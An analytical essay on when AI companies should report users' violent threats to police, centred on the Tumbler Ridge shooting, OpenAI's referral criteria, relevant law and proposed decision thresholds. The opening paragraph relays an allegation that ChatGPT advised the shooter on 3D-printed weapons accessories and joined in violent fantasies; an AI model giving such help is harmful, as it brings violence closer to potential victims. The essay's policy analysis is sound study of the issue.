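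Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, relays a later media allegation that ChatGPT advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories, and engaged in graphic violent fantasies, in the months before the attack. Any of those chats that took place after the June ban were presumably on the second account. If so, a lower threshold for calling the police would not have helped with them, because OpenAI had not noticed that she had returned.

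### From a finished plan to a worrying pattern

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting two weeks after the shooting. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, that reviewers in June had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the "target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT. The letter does not list the old criteria, but it implies that reviewers had looked for all three.

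The old criteria would cover a man who writes that he will shoot his former manager with his brother's rifle on Friday, but not someone who describes shooting up an unnamed school in more detail every night for a week. Few harmless people name a victim, a weapon and a day, so requiring all three should produce few false alarms. The Tennessee girl who was arrested for a joke about "Thursday", for example, had not mentioned a weapon, so she would not have met the criteria.

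The old criteria require something close to a complete plan. The attackers whom Fein and Vossekuil studied had usually planned slowly, and someone at an early stage has not set a date. A user might stop telling ChatGPT anything before he meets the criteria.

OpenAI changed the evidence it requires but kept the words "imminent and credible". "Imminent" is a poor fit for the Tumbler Ridge attack, which came eight months after the ban. Canadian courts have read the word more loosely. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case about when a danger to the public overrides a lawyer's duty of secrecy, the Supreme Court of Canada suggested that a clear vow to kill someone after leaving prison in three years could count as imminent. On that reading, a danger is imminent if it is serious enough to need action now, even if the violence is far off. OpenAI has not explained which reading its reviewers use.

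The wording of a reporting standard may matter less than who applies it. At one company, employees and management read the same chats and disagreed about whether to call the police. According to The Next Web (2026), the employees who wanted to call saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", and management used almost the same phrase when it decided against calling. A spokesperson later said that the company had applied a "higher threshold".

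O'Leary's letter also states that OpenAI would refer the June account if it discovered it today. This is hard to test because the company now knows what the user did, which makes the chats more alarming to read, and because it has resisted showing them to outsiders. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the company would not hand them over. OpenAI says it gave the logs to the RCMP in response to a legal request, and the province eventually got them through its lawsuit. The company is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

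OpenAI could test the letter's claim fairly with little effort. It could take the June file, remove the name, mix it with a few hundred other accounts it banned for violent content in the same months, and give them all to trained reviewers who had never heard of the case. If most reviewers referred the June account, the claim would be much more believable. The test would also show how many of the other accounts they referred, the figure missing from the letter.

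Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 accounts a year look like the June one, with days of violent scenes and no stated plan, and that two of those users later attack somebody. If reviewers can't tell the accounts apart, any rule that reports one of them to the police will report all 1,000, including 998 people who would have hurt nobody. Many of those people would be novelists, players of violent games and unhappy teenagers.

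Whether 998 is too many depends on what the police do. An officer who checks the name against police records, finds nothing and closes the file does modest harm, but armed officers at the door could do a great deal. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a records check alone would have turned up the mental-health calls and the guns. The same check would do more harm to harmless users who already have police records, and it would repeat existing bias in places where the police stop some groups more than others.

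According to the letter, OpenAI did some of the work on its new criteria "several months" earlier, so it may have loosened its rule before the shooting, when it had already banned the June account. Reviewing banned accounts whenever the criteria change would involve far fewer accounts than monitoring everyone. According to Diab, Altman assured Solomon in March that OpenAI would review past cases under the new protocol. The company also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

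### How many people OpenAI reports

In August 2025, two months after it banned Van Rootselaar, OpenAI first announced that it might refer users to the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes its statement that, when a case involves imminent danger to others, "we may refer it to law enforcement". In its April 2026 account of the process, OpenAI dropped the "may" and said that it notifies the police in such cases.

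OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. ChatGPT already had about 800 million weekly users when The New York Times described the alert system, so that is roughly one referral per four million users. The count alone isn't enough to judge whether OpenAI refers too few users or too many. If ChatGPT's users commit murder at a rate of only one per 100,000 a year, well below the world average, about 2,000 of them will kill somebody in any given quarter. Most of them will never mention it to a chatbot. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many did mention it, or how many of the 200 referrals involved someone dangerous.

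For comparison with the 200, OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that the company received ten emergency requests from authorities in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 such requests for the first half of 2026. So the company, rather than the police, seems to initiate most urgent disclosures.

The same page records 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material over those six months. US law requires these reports, which were about 300 times as frequent as referrals for violence. Part of the difference is that software can recognise a known image by its digital fingerprint, while a referral for violence requires somebody to judge what a user means and might do. But the figure also gives some idea of how large a compulsory system can become.

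The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the people who make that judgement as a tiny group that has to read through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. A looser threshold would add to their work, because a week of dark fantasies takes much more thought to assess than a chat that names a target and a date. If OpenAI loosens the threshold without hiring more reviewers, the group will either read each case faster or reach the urgent ones later.

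OpenAI says its referrals disrupt violent plots, and its October post linked to two news reports in support. Rijo describes both. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of spending two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody. On August 13 a court released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

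The Brazilian report may well have protected a child, and the old criteria could have missed a two-month pattern of such talk. But the man left custody on August 13 after 54 days, so he entered it around June 20. This referral therefore apparently belongs to the second quarter and is not among the 200. Rijo also points out that OpenAI has not revealed how many referrals led to arrests, how many concerned threats to particular people, or which countries they went to. The company has promised a safety report early in 2027 but has not committed to publishing any of those figures.

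Anthropic has disclosed less than OpenAI. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* counts two referrals within six weeks, one of a San Francisco user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive and one of a woman in Florida. OpenAI's "imminent and credible" threshold is vague, but critics can hold the company to it. Anthropic has published no threshold, so its users can't compare their treatment with any standard. In the San Francisco case, the company was also judging an alleged threat against its own chief executive.

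### What the law allows and what it demands

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US federal law, generally forbids companies that carry or store people's messages from giving the contents to the government without legal process. The law allows but does not oblige a company to disclose the contents when it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

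This limits how far an American company can lower its threshold. A company would struggle to show an emergency when a user seems troubled and might be dangerous next year, so reporting him could break the privacy law. The company might argue that he agreed to such reports in the terms of service, or that a law written for email does not cover chatbots. The second argument would leave his chats with less protection than his email. Canada's federal privacy law has a similar exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security.

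Therapists in California have had a duty to act since 1976. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, thought him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

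In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, such as by warning the victim or telling the police, once he determines, or by the standards of his profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The words "should have" made the test partly objective, so a therapist who sincerely missed the danger could still be liable. California's legislature later narrowed the duty to cases in which the patient has told the therapist of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

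In the Tarasoff case, the psychologist called the police but didn't warn Tarasoff. This makes it harder to argue that calling the police is enough. But an AI company often can't warn the target, because it may not know who that person is.

A chatbot company also differs from a therapist because it has not examined the user and no profession's standards define what it should have noticed. These differences weaken the analogy, but OpenAI already has people reading the worst conversations, with advice from mental health experts. The negligence suits over Tumbler Ridge will press courts to decide whether this review makes the company legally responsible. Even if judges extended the narrower Californian duty to chatbots, it would cover the June account only if the user had named or clearly described a victim.

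As of early December 2026, no law in either country seems to require AI companies to report users' threats of violence to the police. California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but has no provision on reporting threats against other people. Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee on December 5, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

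Under the bill, when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, a chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a person available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. Companies that break the rules could pay up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Read literally, the duty would send the man with the stolen lasagne to a crisis worker, so its effect depends heavily on whether the regulator expects chatbots to recognise exaggeration.

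On police reporting, the bill would require companies only to tell a new regulator what criteria, if any, they use for alerting the RCMP, as Luke Neilson explains in The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions*. Neilson, of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian group campaigning against the bill, fears that vague duties and large fines will push companies to report harmless people anyway. The bill doesn't fine anyone for failing to call the police, so the pressure would be indirect, but a company that has published its criteria will not want to explain why it ignored them. The Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), acknowledges that the bill engages both freedom of expression and the right against unreasonable search.

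The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises a US proposal named after the country's crisis line and emergency number. Companies would have to write, publish and follow a policy on violence. After human review, they would refer "credible, specific, and imminent" threats to the police, and they would use their own discretion when a chat is worrying but not clearly illegal. If the June account contained no specific plan, as OpenAI maintains, this proposal would have left the decision to the same managers.

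| Rule | What triggers it | What has to happen | The June 2025 account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's old criteria | Credible and imminent risk, apparently with a target, means and timing | Referral, by the company's own choice | Not covered, management decided |
| OpenAI's current criteria | Credible and imminent risk, even without those details | Referral, by the company's own choice | Covered, according to OpenAI |
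| *Tarasoff*, as later narrowed | A patient tells a therapist of a serious threat to an identifiable victim | Reasonable steps to protect the victim | Only if courts extended the duty to chatbots and she had identified a victim |
| Bill C-34 | A user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure | Interruption and a human crisis service | Only if she had expressed an intention |
| *Between 988 and 911* | A credible, specific and imminent threat | Referral after human review | Probably left to the company |

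### Who should judge a doubtful case

Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible. He wants a law requiring chatbot companies to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do for transactions that may involve crime. The Tumbler Ridge case partly supports him, because the facts that made the chats so alarming were in police files.

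Marple also told The New York Times that OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that might reflect badly on its product. A referral can show the police that the chatbot gave the user ideas. The allegation about the 3D-printed accessories, if true, is an example of something a company might not want them to read. A duty to report would prevent a company from acting on that reluctance, which voluntary criteria can't do, however well worded.

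*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page on which the US law firm Edelson sought clients among the victims' families, asks whether OpenAI had weighed the risk of not reporting or only the risk of reporting too much. The question is fair, though the firm stands to gain from the answer. OpenAI had told a Canadian newspaper that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. The school cases in Tennessee and Florida show that this distress is real. But it is a much smaller harm than a shooting, so the argument against frequent referrals has to rest on how many such visits there would be for each attack prevented.

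Diab opposes a duty to report because companies would send the police every ambiguous chat to protect themselves. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that officers can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable". Both objections apply more strongly to a duty with heavy fines than to a company that lowers its own threshold and keeps its reviewers. OpenAI could double its referrals, to about 130 a month worldwide, without overwhelming anyone, though other companies would presumably add theirs.

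Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, believes companies have an ethical obligation to act on threats, but he opposes a legal one. If the government forced companies to look for dangerous users, courts might treat the companies as government agents. Their searches could then violate the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and prosecutors might be unable to use the evidence. US law on child abuse material reduces this risk by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look. *Between 988 and 911* takes the same approach, with no general duty to monitor. The weakness of this approach is that a company can reduce what it has to report by searching less.

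A lower threshold also makes it easier to swat someone, meaning to report an invented emergency so that armed officers raid the victim's home. Al-Sibai asks how OpenAI would stop someone from opening an account in another person's name and typing threats into it. The old criteria gave little protection against this, because an impostor could easily invent a target, a weapon and a date. It would probably help more to check whether the account is new, where its user logs in and whether it contains anything except threats.

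Reporting users may also make people stop confiding, a harm that is especially hard to measure. Criminal defence lawyers, who regularly write about violence, have raised this worry about ChatGPT, and so have people who use it to talk through thoughts they would tell nobody else. Some evidence comes from laws on therapists' duty to warn, which US states adopted at different times. The economist Griffin Edwards compared these states in a 2014 study and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The effect is surprisingly large for a rule that applies to so few killers, and other changes in those states may explain part of it. People may also be less careful with a chatbot than with a therapist, as when Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI had banned her.

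Some commentators would send doubtful cases to an independent body staffed by professional threat assessors, which would pass only the serious ones to the police. Diab objects that this body would still be working from fragments of conversation, which is true if it receives only chats. If it could also check police and firearms records, it would have had the facts that OpenAI lacked in the Tumbler Ridge case, and it could have closed most of the other 999 files without a home visit. But a public agency would then hold the private conversations of many harmless people, so it would need a short deadline for deleting them.

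Machado would add a clear legal threshold, human review, a direct route to the police for emergencies and some form of redress for people a company wrongly flags. To seek redress, a person needs to see what the company sent. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A man who writes "and then I'd shoot them" may be answering a chatbot that asked him how his story ends, or one that had spent an hour trying to talk him out of violence. A referral should therefore contain both sides of the conversation, including anything that embarrasses the company.

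## Which legal test fits which decision, and what does each get wrong?

Courts designed their tests for threats to decide whom the state may punish for speaking, but a police officer who receives a referral needs to know whether the user is likely to hurt someone. An AI company makes both kinds of decision. It is partly punishing a man when it bans him for sending threats, and it is trying to protect the target when it reports a man who has described a plan.

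Little published work helps a company choose between the tests. The closest is *Assessing Online True Threats and Their Impacts* (2023), by Kovacs-Goodman and Schoenauer Sebag, one of whom had been a machine learning engineer on Twitter's safety team. It discusses how courts should judge online threats, including the difference between a direct message and a public post. But it focuses on what prosecutors should have to prove and doesn't propose a test for software.

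### The tests as instructions

Nobody seems to have published the legal tests in a form that a model could follow. A company could write them like this, and add the question that threat assessors ask:

1. Reasonable listener: "Read everything else the speaker said. Then consider who received the words and how they know the speaker. Would a reasonable person in their position take the words as a serious statement that the speaker intends violence? If only a chatbot received them, imagine an ordinary person reading the whole conversation. Ignore what the speaker may privately have meant."
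2. Recklessness: "Apply the first instruction. If the answer is yes, look for evidence that the speaker saw a substantial risk that people would take the words as a threat, and went ahead. If you find none, answer 'not shown'."
3. Purpose: "Apply the first instruction. If the answer is yes, look for evidence that the speaker wanted somebody to feel threatened. If you find none, answer 'not shown'."
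4. Threat assessment: "Ignore whether the words are a threat. Does anything the speaker has said or done suggest that he is moving towards violence, such as choosing a target, getting a weapon or learning somebody's routine? List the facts that a person should check."

The first instruction follows the order in Griffin's *Searching for Truth in the First Amendment's True Threat Doctrine* (2022), which proposes that courts consider the rest of what the speaker said before the medium and the relationship. The second and third instructions start with the reasonable listener because the Supreme Court kept that step in *Counterman*.

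"Not shown" is a separate answer from "no" because a company may need to treat them differently. A court acquits a defendant if the prosecution can't show what he was thinking. A company that treated "not shown" as "harmless" would be applying the presumption of innocence even to small decisions, such as whether to ask a question.

### Five messages

Suppose a model applies all four instructions to these messages, with the context given here.

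- The brother: a woman texts her sister, "He told Mum about my tattoo. He dies tonight."
- The minister: a man posts on a hunting forum, "If they ban hunting, the minister's the first thing I'll shoot." Like most people there, he owns a rifle.
- The singer: the man who wrongly believes that a singer is his girlfriend, and who has messaged her for two years despite her blocks, writes, "I'll be waiting at your door with the knife." He thinks it is a private joke.
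- The inspector: a restaurant owner emails a health inspector the night before she files her report. "Nice family you have. The boys seem happy at St Mark's." She has never told him that she has children.
- The manager: a man tells a chatbot, "Friday at six, behind the depot. My brother's rifle is already in the car, and she won't see me coming." He has been complaining about the manager who sacked him, and he assumes that nobody will ever read the chat.

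| Message | Reasonable listener | Recklessness | Purpose | Threat assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brother | No | No | No | No |
| The minister | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Not on this alone, but check |
| The singer | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |
| The inspector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| The manager | Yes | Not shown | No | Yes, urgently |

The tests give the same result for the brother even though the text contains a target and a time. The sister knows about the tattoo and has heard this sort of thing before.

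Other hunters would probably take the post about the minister as a boast, much as the crowd took Robert Watts's remark about President Johnson. If so, the inquiry ends there under all three legal tests, and recklessness and purpose don't matter, even if the man knew that a few readers might be alarmed. A threat assessor would still want to know whether he has shown any interest in where the minister lives or when she meets the public. If he has, the post deserves much more attention.

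The singer has good reason to be frightened, so the reasonable-listener test is met. The other two legal tests depend on the speaker's state of mind, which the model can't examine, and neither covers him if he sincerely thinks he is joking. He may still turn up at her door, so he clearly counts as a threat under threat assessment.

The inspector's case is almost the reverse. There is no good innocent reason to mention her sons' school the night before she files a report, so the owner's purpose is fairly easy to infer. In *Counterman* at the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice Sotomayor noted that juries routinely infer people's intent from their words and conduct. The owner's next step is much less certain. He may be bluffing, like the creditor who owns no weapon, though he has found out where the boys go to school. A person should look into that, and the inspector needs to know about it either way.

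The manager is in more danger than anyone else in the table, yet the man who means to kill her would not be guilty under the purpose test. He doesn't want her to feel threatened, because a warning would spoil his plan. The recklessness test also fits him badly, because he can't be ignoring the risk of alarming readers if he believes there are none. Criminal law has other ways to deal with him, such as treating his preparations as an attempt once they go far enough. A company that borrowed only the law on threats would have no substitute for those other laws.

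These verdicts also depend on context. A reasonable listener who saw only "Nice family you have. The boys seem happy at St Mark's" would take it for small talk, and a classifier that received only "He dies tonight" would have little reason to think of a tattoo.

### Whom the model imagines as reasonable

The reasonable-listener test leads to over-enforcement when the model applies it from the wrong listener's perspective. Slang and dark humour are affected most, because they sound worse to outsiders than to the people using them. Kovacs-Goodman and Schoenauer Sebag recount that, at the oral argument in *Counterman*, Justice Barrett raised the case of a law professor who reads lynching threats aloud in a class on the segregated South. A student who didn't understand the lesson might fear for her safety. The context should protect the professor, but only if the hypothetical listener knows that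 this is a history lesson.

There is some evidence that language models can stand in for ordinary people here. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) used them to repeat three published studies of how the public judges negligence, consent and contracts. Across nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, the models reproduced several patterns that lawyers would not expect, such as judging carelessness more by what is socially normal than by weighing costs against benefits. Judging threats by what is normal would help the woman with the tattoo, provided the model knows what is normal between her and her sister.

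Newer work is less reassuring. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people 25 legal questions with numerical answers, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones but varied much less. Nearly every model answered 24 hours to the landlord question. The models' answers also tended to favour the government. Their median for how long it may reasonably detain an immigrant before deportation was 90 days, compared with 10 days for people.

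Across all 25 questions combined, the models' answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people than to other people's. The differences were small but consistent. None of the questions concerned threats. Patel and colleagues found no significant difference between models and people on the nearest one, which asked how many inappropriate comments a coworker can make before someone should tell a supervisor. The study therefore gives a reason to test for bias in judgments about threats, but it doesn't show that such bias exists.

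The uniformity of models' answers is probably the more serious problem. Twelve jurors may split over whether a rap lyric is a threat, and the split is a sign that the case is doubtful. A company that asks one model twelve times, or asks twelve different models, may get the same answer each time because the models learned from similar material. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people with different backgrounds.

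A company can reduce these errors by making the model name the specific listener, such as "the sister" or "the inspector". If the model imagines "a reasonable person" instead, it too easily assumes someone like the people who wrote most of its training data. But naming a specific listener can also cause errors. If everyone on the hunting forum jokes about shooting ministers, no member will be alarmed by a man who means it. The model should therefore also consider outsiders likely to see the post, as the High Court did with Paul Chambers's joke about the airport.

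Kovacs-Goodman and Schoenauer Sebag argue that a recklessness test avoids the bias in objective tests. That seems too optimistic, because a prejudiced jury can still go wrong at the first step, when it decides whether the words were a threat. The second step, when the jury judges the speaker's state of mind, gives a misread speaker another chance. But a model that misread a speaker's slang would probably rely on the same misreading to judge his state of mind.

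### What tests of the speaker's mind miss

Recklessness and purpose tests catch too few threats when the text doesn't reveal what the speaker was thinking, which is most of the time. Kovacs-Goodman and Schoenauer Sebag suggest that a culture of impulsive commenting online may make it even harder to prove that anyone consciously disregarded a risk. They also suggest the opposite effect, because a post that thousands of strangers can read carries more risk than a remark in a pub. Neither argument applies well to chatbots, where a user may write impulsively and has no audience to frighten.

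These tests also reward people who claim to be joking. If "only kidding" changes the answer from "yes" to "not shown", the restaurant owner can add a smiling face to his email to avoid a "yes", and the inspector will still understand the threat. Barrett warned in *Counterman* about devious speakers of this kind. A trial offers some protection, because a prosecutor can question the man or find the message in which he told a friend that he was going to scare her, but a classifier has only the email to go on.

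Disclaimers can hurt honest people too. Someone who writes "I know how this sounds, but I could honestly kill him" shows that she considered how others might take her words, and a model following the recklessness instruction too literally could count that as proof of awareness. The instruction's first step should clear both her and someone who writes only "I could honestly kill him", but when that step fails, her disclaimer makes her more likely to be judged reckless. The model should treat a disclaimer as weak evidence and check whether the rest of the conversation fits it.

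Threat assessment has different weaknesses. It is too strict with people who have innocent reasons to discuss weapons and routines, such as the crime novelist, or Leah, who has learned her former husband's habits to avoid him. It can also be too lenient with people who make threats they don't intend to carry out. If the restaurant owner would never touch the boys, a threat assessor may close the file while the inspector is still driving them to school by a different road every day. Threat assessment alone might not account for her fear, as the reasonable-listener test does.

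### When is it worth acting?

Every test will make mistakes, so a company also has to decide which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error it prefers. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) makes this argument about large-scale moderation. A simple calculation quantifies the choice.

Let p be the probability that the person is dangerous. Let C1 be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the harm done by acting against someone harmless, and C2 the cost of a miss, meaning the harm done by failing to act against someone dangerous. If the company acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1, because it makes a mistake only when the person is harmless. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C2. Acting is better when

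p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

which rearranges to

p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

Doctors reason in much the same way when they decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so the harm of a miss can be set at 1. If a mistaken police report does a quarter as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. If an unnecessary question does a hundredth as much harm, the threshold is 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or about 1%.

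The table adds two other actions for comparison. The first three costs are invented. The last comes from the 18th-century English judge William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than one innocent person suffer.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm, if a miss costs 1 | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question | 0.01 | about 1% |
| Pause an account for a day | 0.05 | about 5% |
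| Report to the police | 0.25 | 20% |
| Convict someone of a crime | 10 | about 91% |

These decisions need different thresholds. A company that used the threshold for calling the police for every decision would say nothing to a user with a 15% chance of attacking someone. If it used the threshold for asking a question for every decision, it would send police to people who were 98% likely to be harmless.

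If an unnecessary question is a hundredth as bad as a missed attack, then a hundred such questions are as bad as one missed attack. When the attack is a killing, that ratio greatly overstates the harm of a question. Tom, for example, said he would kill his boss, Helen, and then asked for her home address. On invented figures, the chance that he had a real plan was about 0.4%, which is below the 1% threshold this ratio gives. But if it takes 10,000 unnecessary questions to equal one missed attack, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and the chatbot clearly should ask him.

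The same exercise helps a company decide whether to report users to the police. In the earlier example of ten plans in ten million conversations, about 9% of the users left after human review had a real plan. That is below 20%, so the company should find out more before it reports them. Accounts like the one OpenAI banned in June 2025 are harder to decide on. If two users in 1,000 later attack somebody, reporting all 1,000 makes sense only if 499 false reports do less harm than one missed attack. Whether they do depends mostly on how the police respond.

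The calculation requires a real probability, and a classifier's score of 0.2 usually isn't one. The probability and the harm must also refer to the same event. The Florida school study, for instance, defined "attack" broadly, so anyone who combined its attack rate with the harm of a killing would act far too readily.

The formula also assumes that acting prevents the harm. If a police visit stops only half of the attacks, reporting a dangerous person avoids only half of C2, and the threshold rises from 20% to 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or about 33%. A question that stops one attack in a hundred is therefore much less useful than it first appears. It helps mainly because the answer can change the company's estimate of the probability before it does anything more serious.

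False alarms harm innocent users and misses harm victims, but the company's own losses don't closely match either harm. A family can sue after a shooting, as dozens of plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge, while a user who had an unpleasant visit from the police may never learn who sent them. A company that considered only its own legal risk would therefore probably report too many people after a scandal. Companies should instead estimate C1, the harm from a false alarm, from the user's side, and account for some users having more to fear from the police than others.

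### A test for each decision

Some legal writers think one test can't suit every case. Brusie, for example, would treat repeated messages differently from a single remark. Barrett wrote in her *Counterman* dissent that legislatures could require more awareness for criminal punishment than for civil orders. An AI company could extend this idea to its own decisions by matching the test to what each decision does to the user.

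A label describes a text, so the reasonable-listener test fits it best. The restaurant owner's email is a threat whatever he meant, and a moderator shouldn't have to prove the owner's intent before hiding it from the inspector's page. The label should note any missing context and shouldn't automatically trigger a punishment.

The chatbot can usually reply without deciding whether someone made a threat. For example, it can ask the hunter why he is so angry at the minister. Threat assessment still helps it choose what to ask about and recognize a worrying answer. When deciding whether to refuse, the chatbot should mainly consider whether its help would bring violence closer, which is threat assessment applied to the request instead of the person. It therefore shouldn't help the former employee time the manager's walk to the car, but it can help the woman with the tattoo plan dinner with her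 brother.

Restricting an account is the decision most like a court's. If the company bans someone to punish him for threatening people, it is fair to ask whether he knew how he sounded, and recklessness is a reasonable standard. A teenager who pasted violent lyrics into a chat should get a warning and an explanation before a ban. But some bans exist to protect a victim. If the singer's admirer uses a chatbot to write his messages to her, the company should stop him whether or not he understands that he is frightening her. Brusie's distinction helps here, since two years of unwanted messages are much less likely to be an innocent misunderstanding than one remark is.

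For reports to the police, threat assessment fits best. The recklessness and purpose tests would both miss the admirer and the man with the rifle, the two people in the table most likely to hurt someone. The reasonable-listener test would catch them, but it would also catch many bluffs. The inspector received the restaurant owner's bluff and can report it herself, whereas the manager doesn't know she is in danger and depends on the company to make a report.

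No decision here requires proof of purpose. A user's purpose is useful evidence when he volunteers it, as the creditor would if he asked a chatbot to make his message scarier. Requiring proof of it would mainly protect people who can hide their aims.

### A trial without a courtroom

The main objection to using these tests in AI systems is that courts apply them at the end of a long process. By then, the prosecution has had to disclose its evidence, a lawyer has argued the other side, and a judge or jury has heard witnesses. A model decides in seconds, and nobody speaks for the user. If it uses the test without the procedure, its decisions might carry the law's authority without the safeguards that make court verdicts reliable.

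Much of this objection is right, and it applies most strongly to tests of the speaker's state of mind. A jury can sometimes work out what a man knew because it hears from him, his friends and the person he frightened. A model's judgment that he was reckless, based on one message, is mostly a guess. The objection is weaker against the reasonable-listener test, though Barrett's version assumes a listener who knows the entire context, which a model seldom has.

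But threat law already governs much more than prison sentences. In her *Counterman* dissent at the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice Barrett listed restraining orders, orders keeping someone away from an airport or a courthouse, expulsions from school and dismissals from work. Several of these resemble an account suspension more than a conviction. The people who impose them often act quickly and on less evidence than a criminal court would need, but they usually give the person a chance to respond, which a company can also do.

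A chatbot has an advantage over a court because it can ask a speaker what he meant right after he says it. Judges spent years working out what Watts and Chambers had meant. A chatbot can also choose steps that are easy to undo, such as a one-day pause, which does limited harm if it is a mistake and gives a person time to read the conversation.

Companies can also copy parts of the procedure. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) propose building disagreement into automated moderation, with separate bodies for separate functions and "contesting algorithms" modelled on opposing sides in court. For a possible threat, one model could argue that the message is serious and another, using the same conversation, that it is harmless, and a person could decide between them. The second model might point out that the woman had spent ten minutes complaining about her tattoo. If both models rely on the same idea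 of a reasonable person, though, they may leave a mistake in that idea unchallenged. It would help to have some reviewers who know the slang or community in question.

Lidsky and Norbut (2018) propose a "context defense" for people charged with making threats, which they think would be especially helpful with social media. A company could do the equivalent by telling a user which words led to his suspension and letting him supply the missing context, such as the song he was quoting. That works for a suspension because the user is there to complain. Colorado also argued in its *Counterman* brief that other parts of criminal law give extra protection to people with mental health conditions. A company that adopts an objective test would have to write its own protections, for instance by offering the singer's admirer a route to medical help when it closes his account.

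Reports to the police are the hardest to fit into such a process. A company can't warn the man with the rifle that it is about to report him and invite him to reply. But it can have a second reviewer argue against the report before it goes out, and it can tell him about the report once the police say it is safe. If he turns out to have been writing a film script, he could then ask the company and the police to correct their records.
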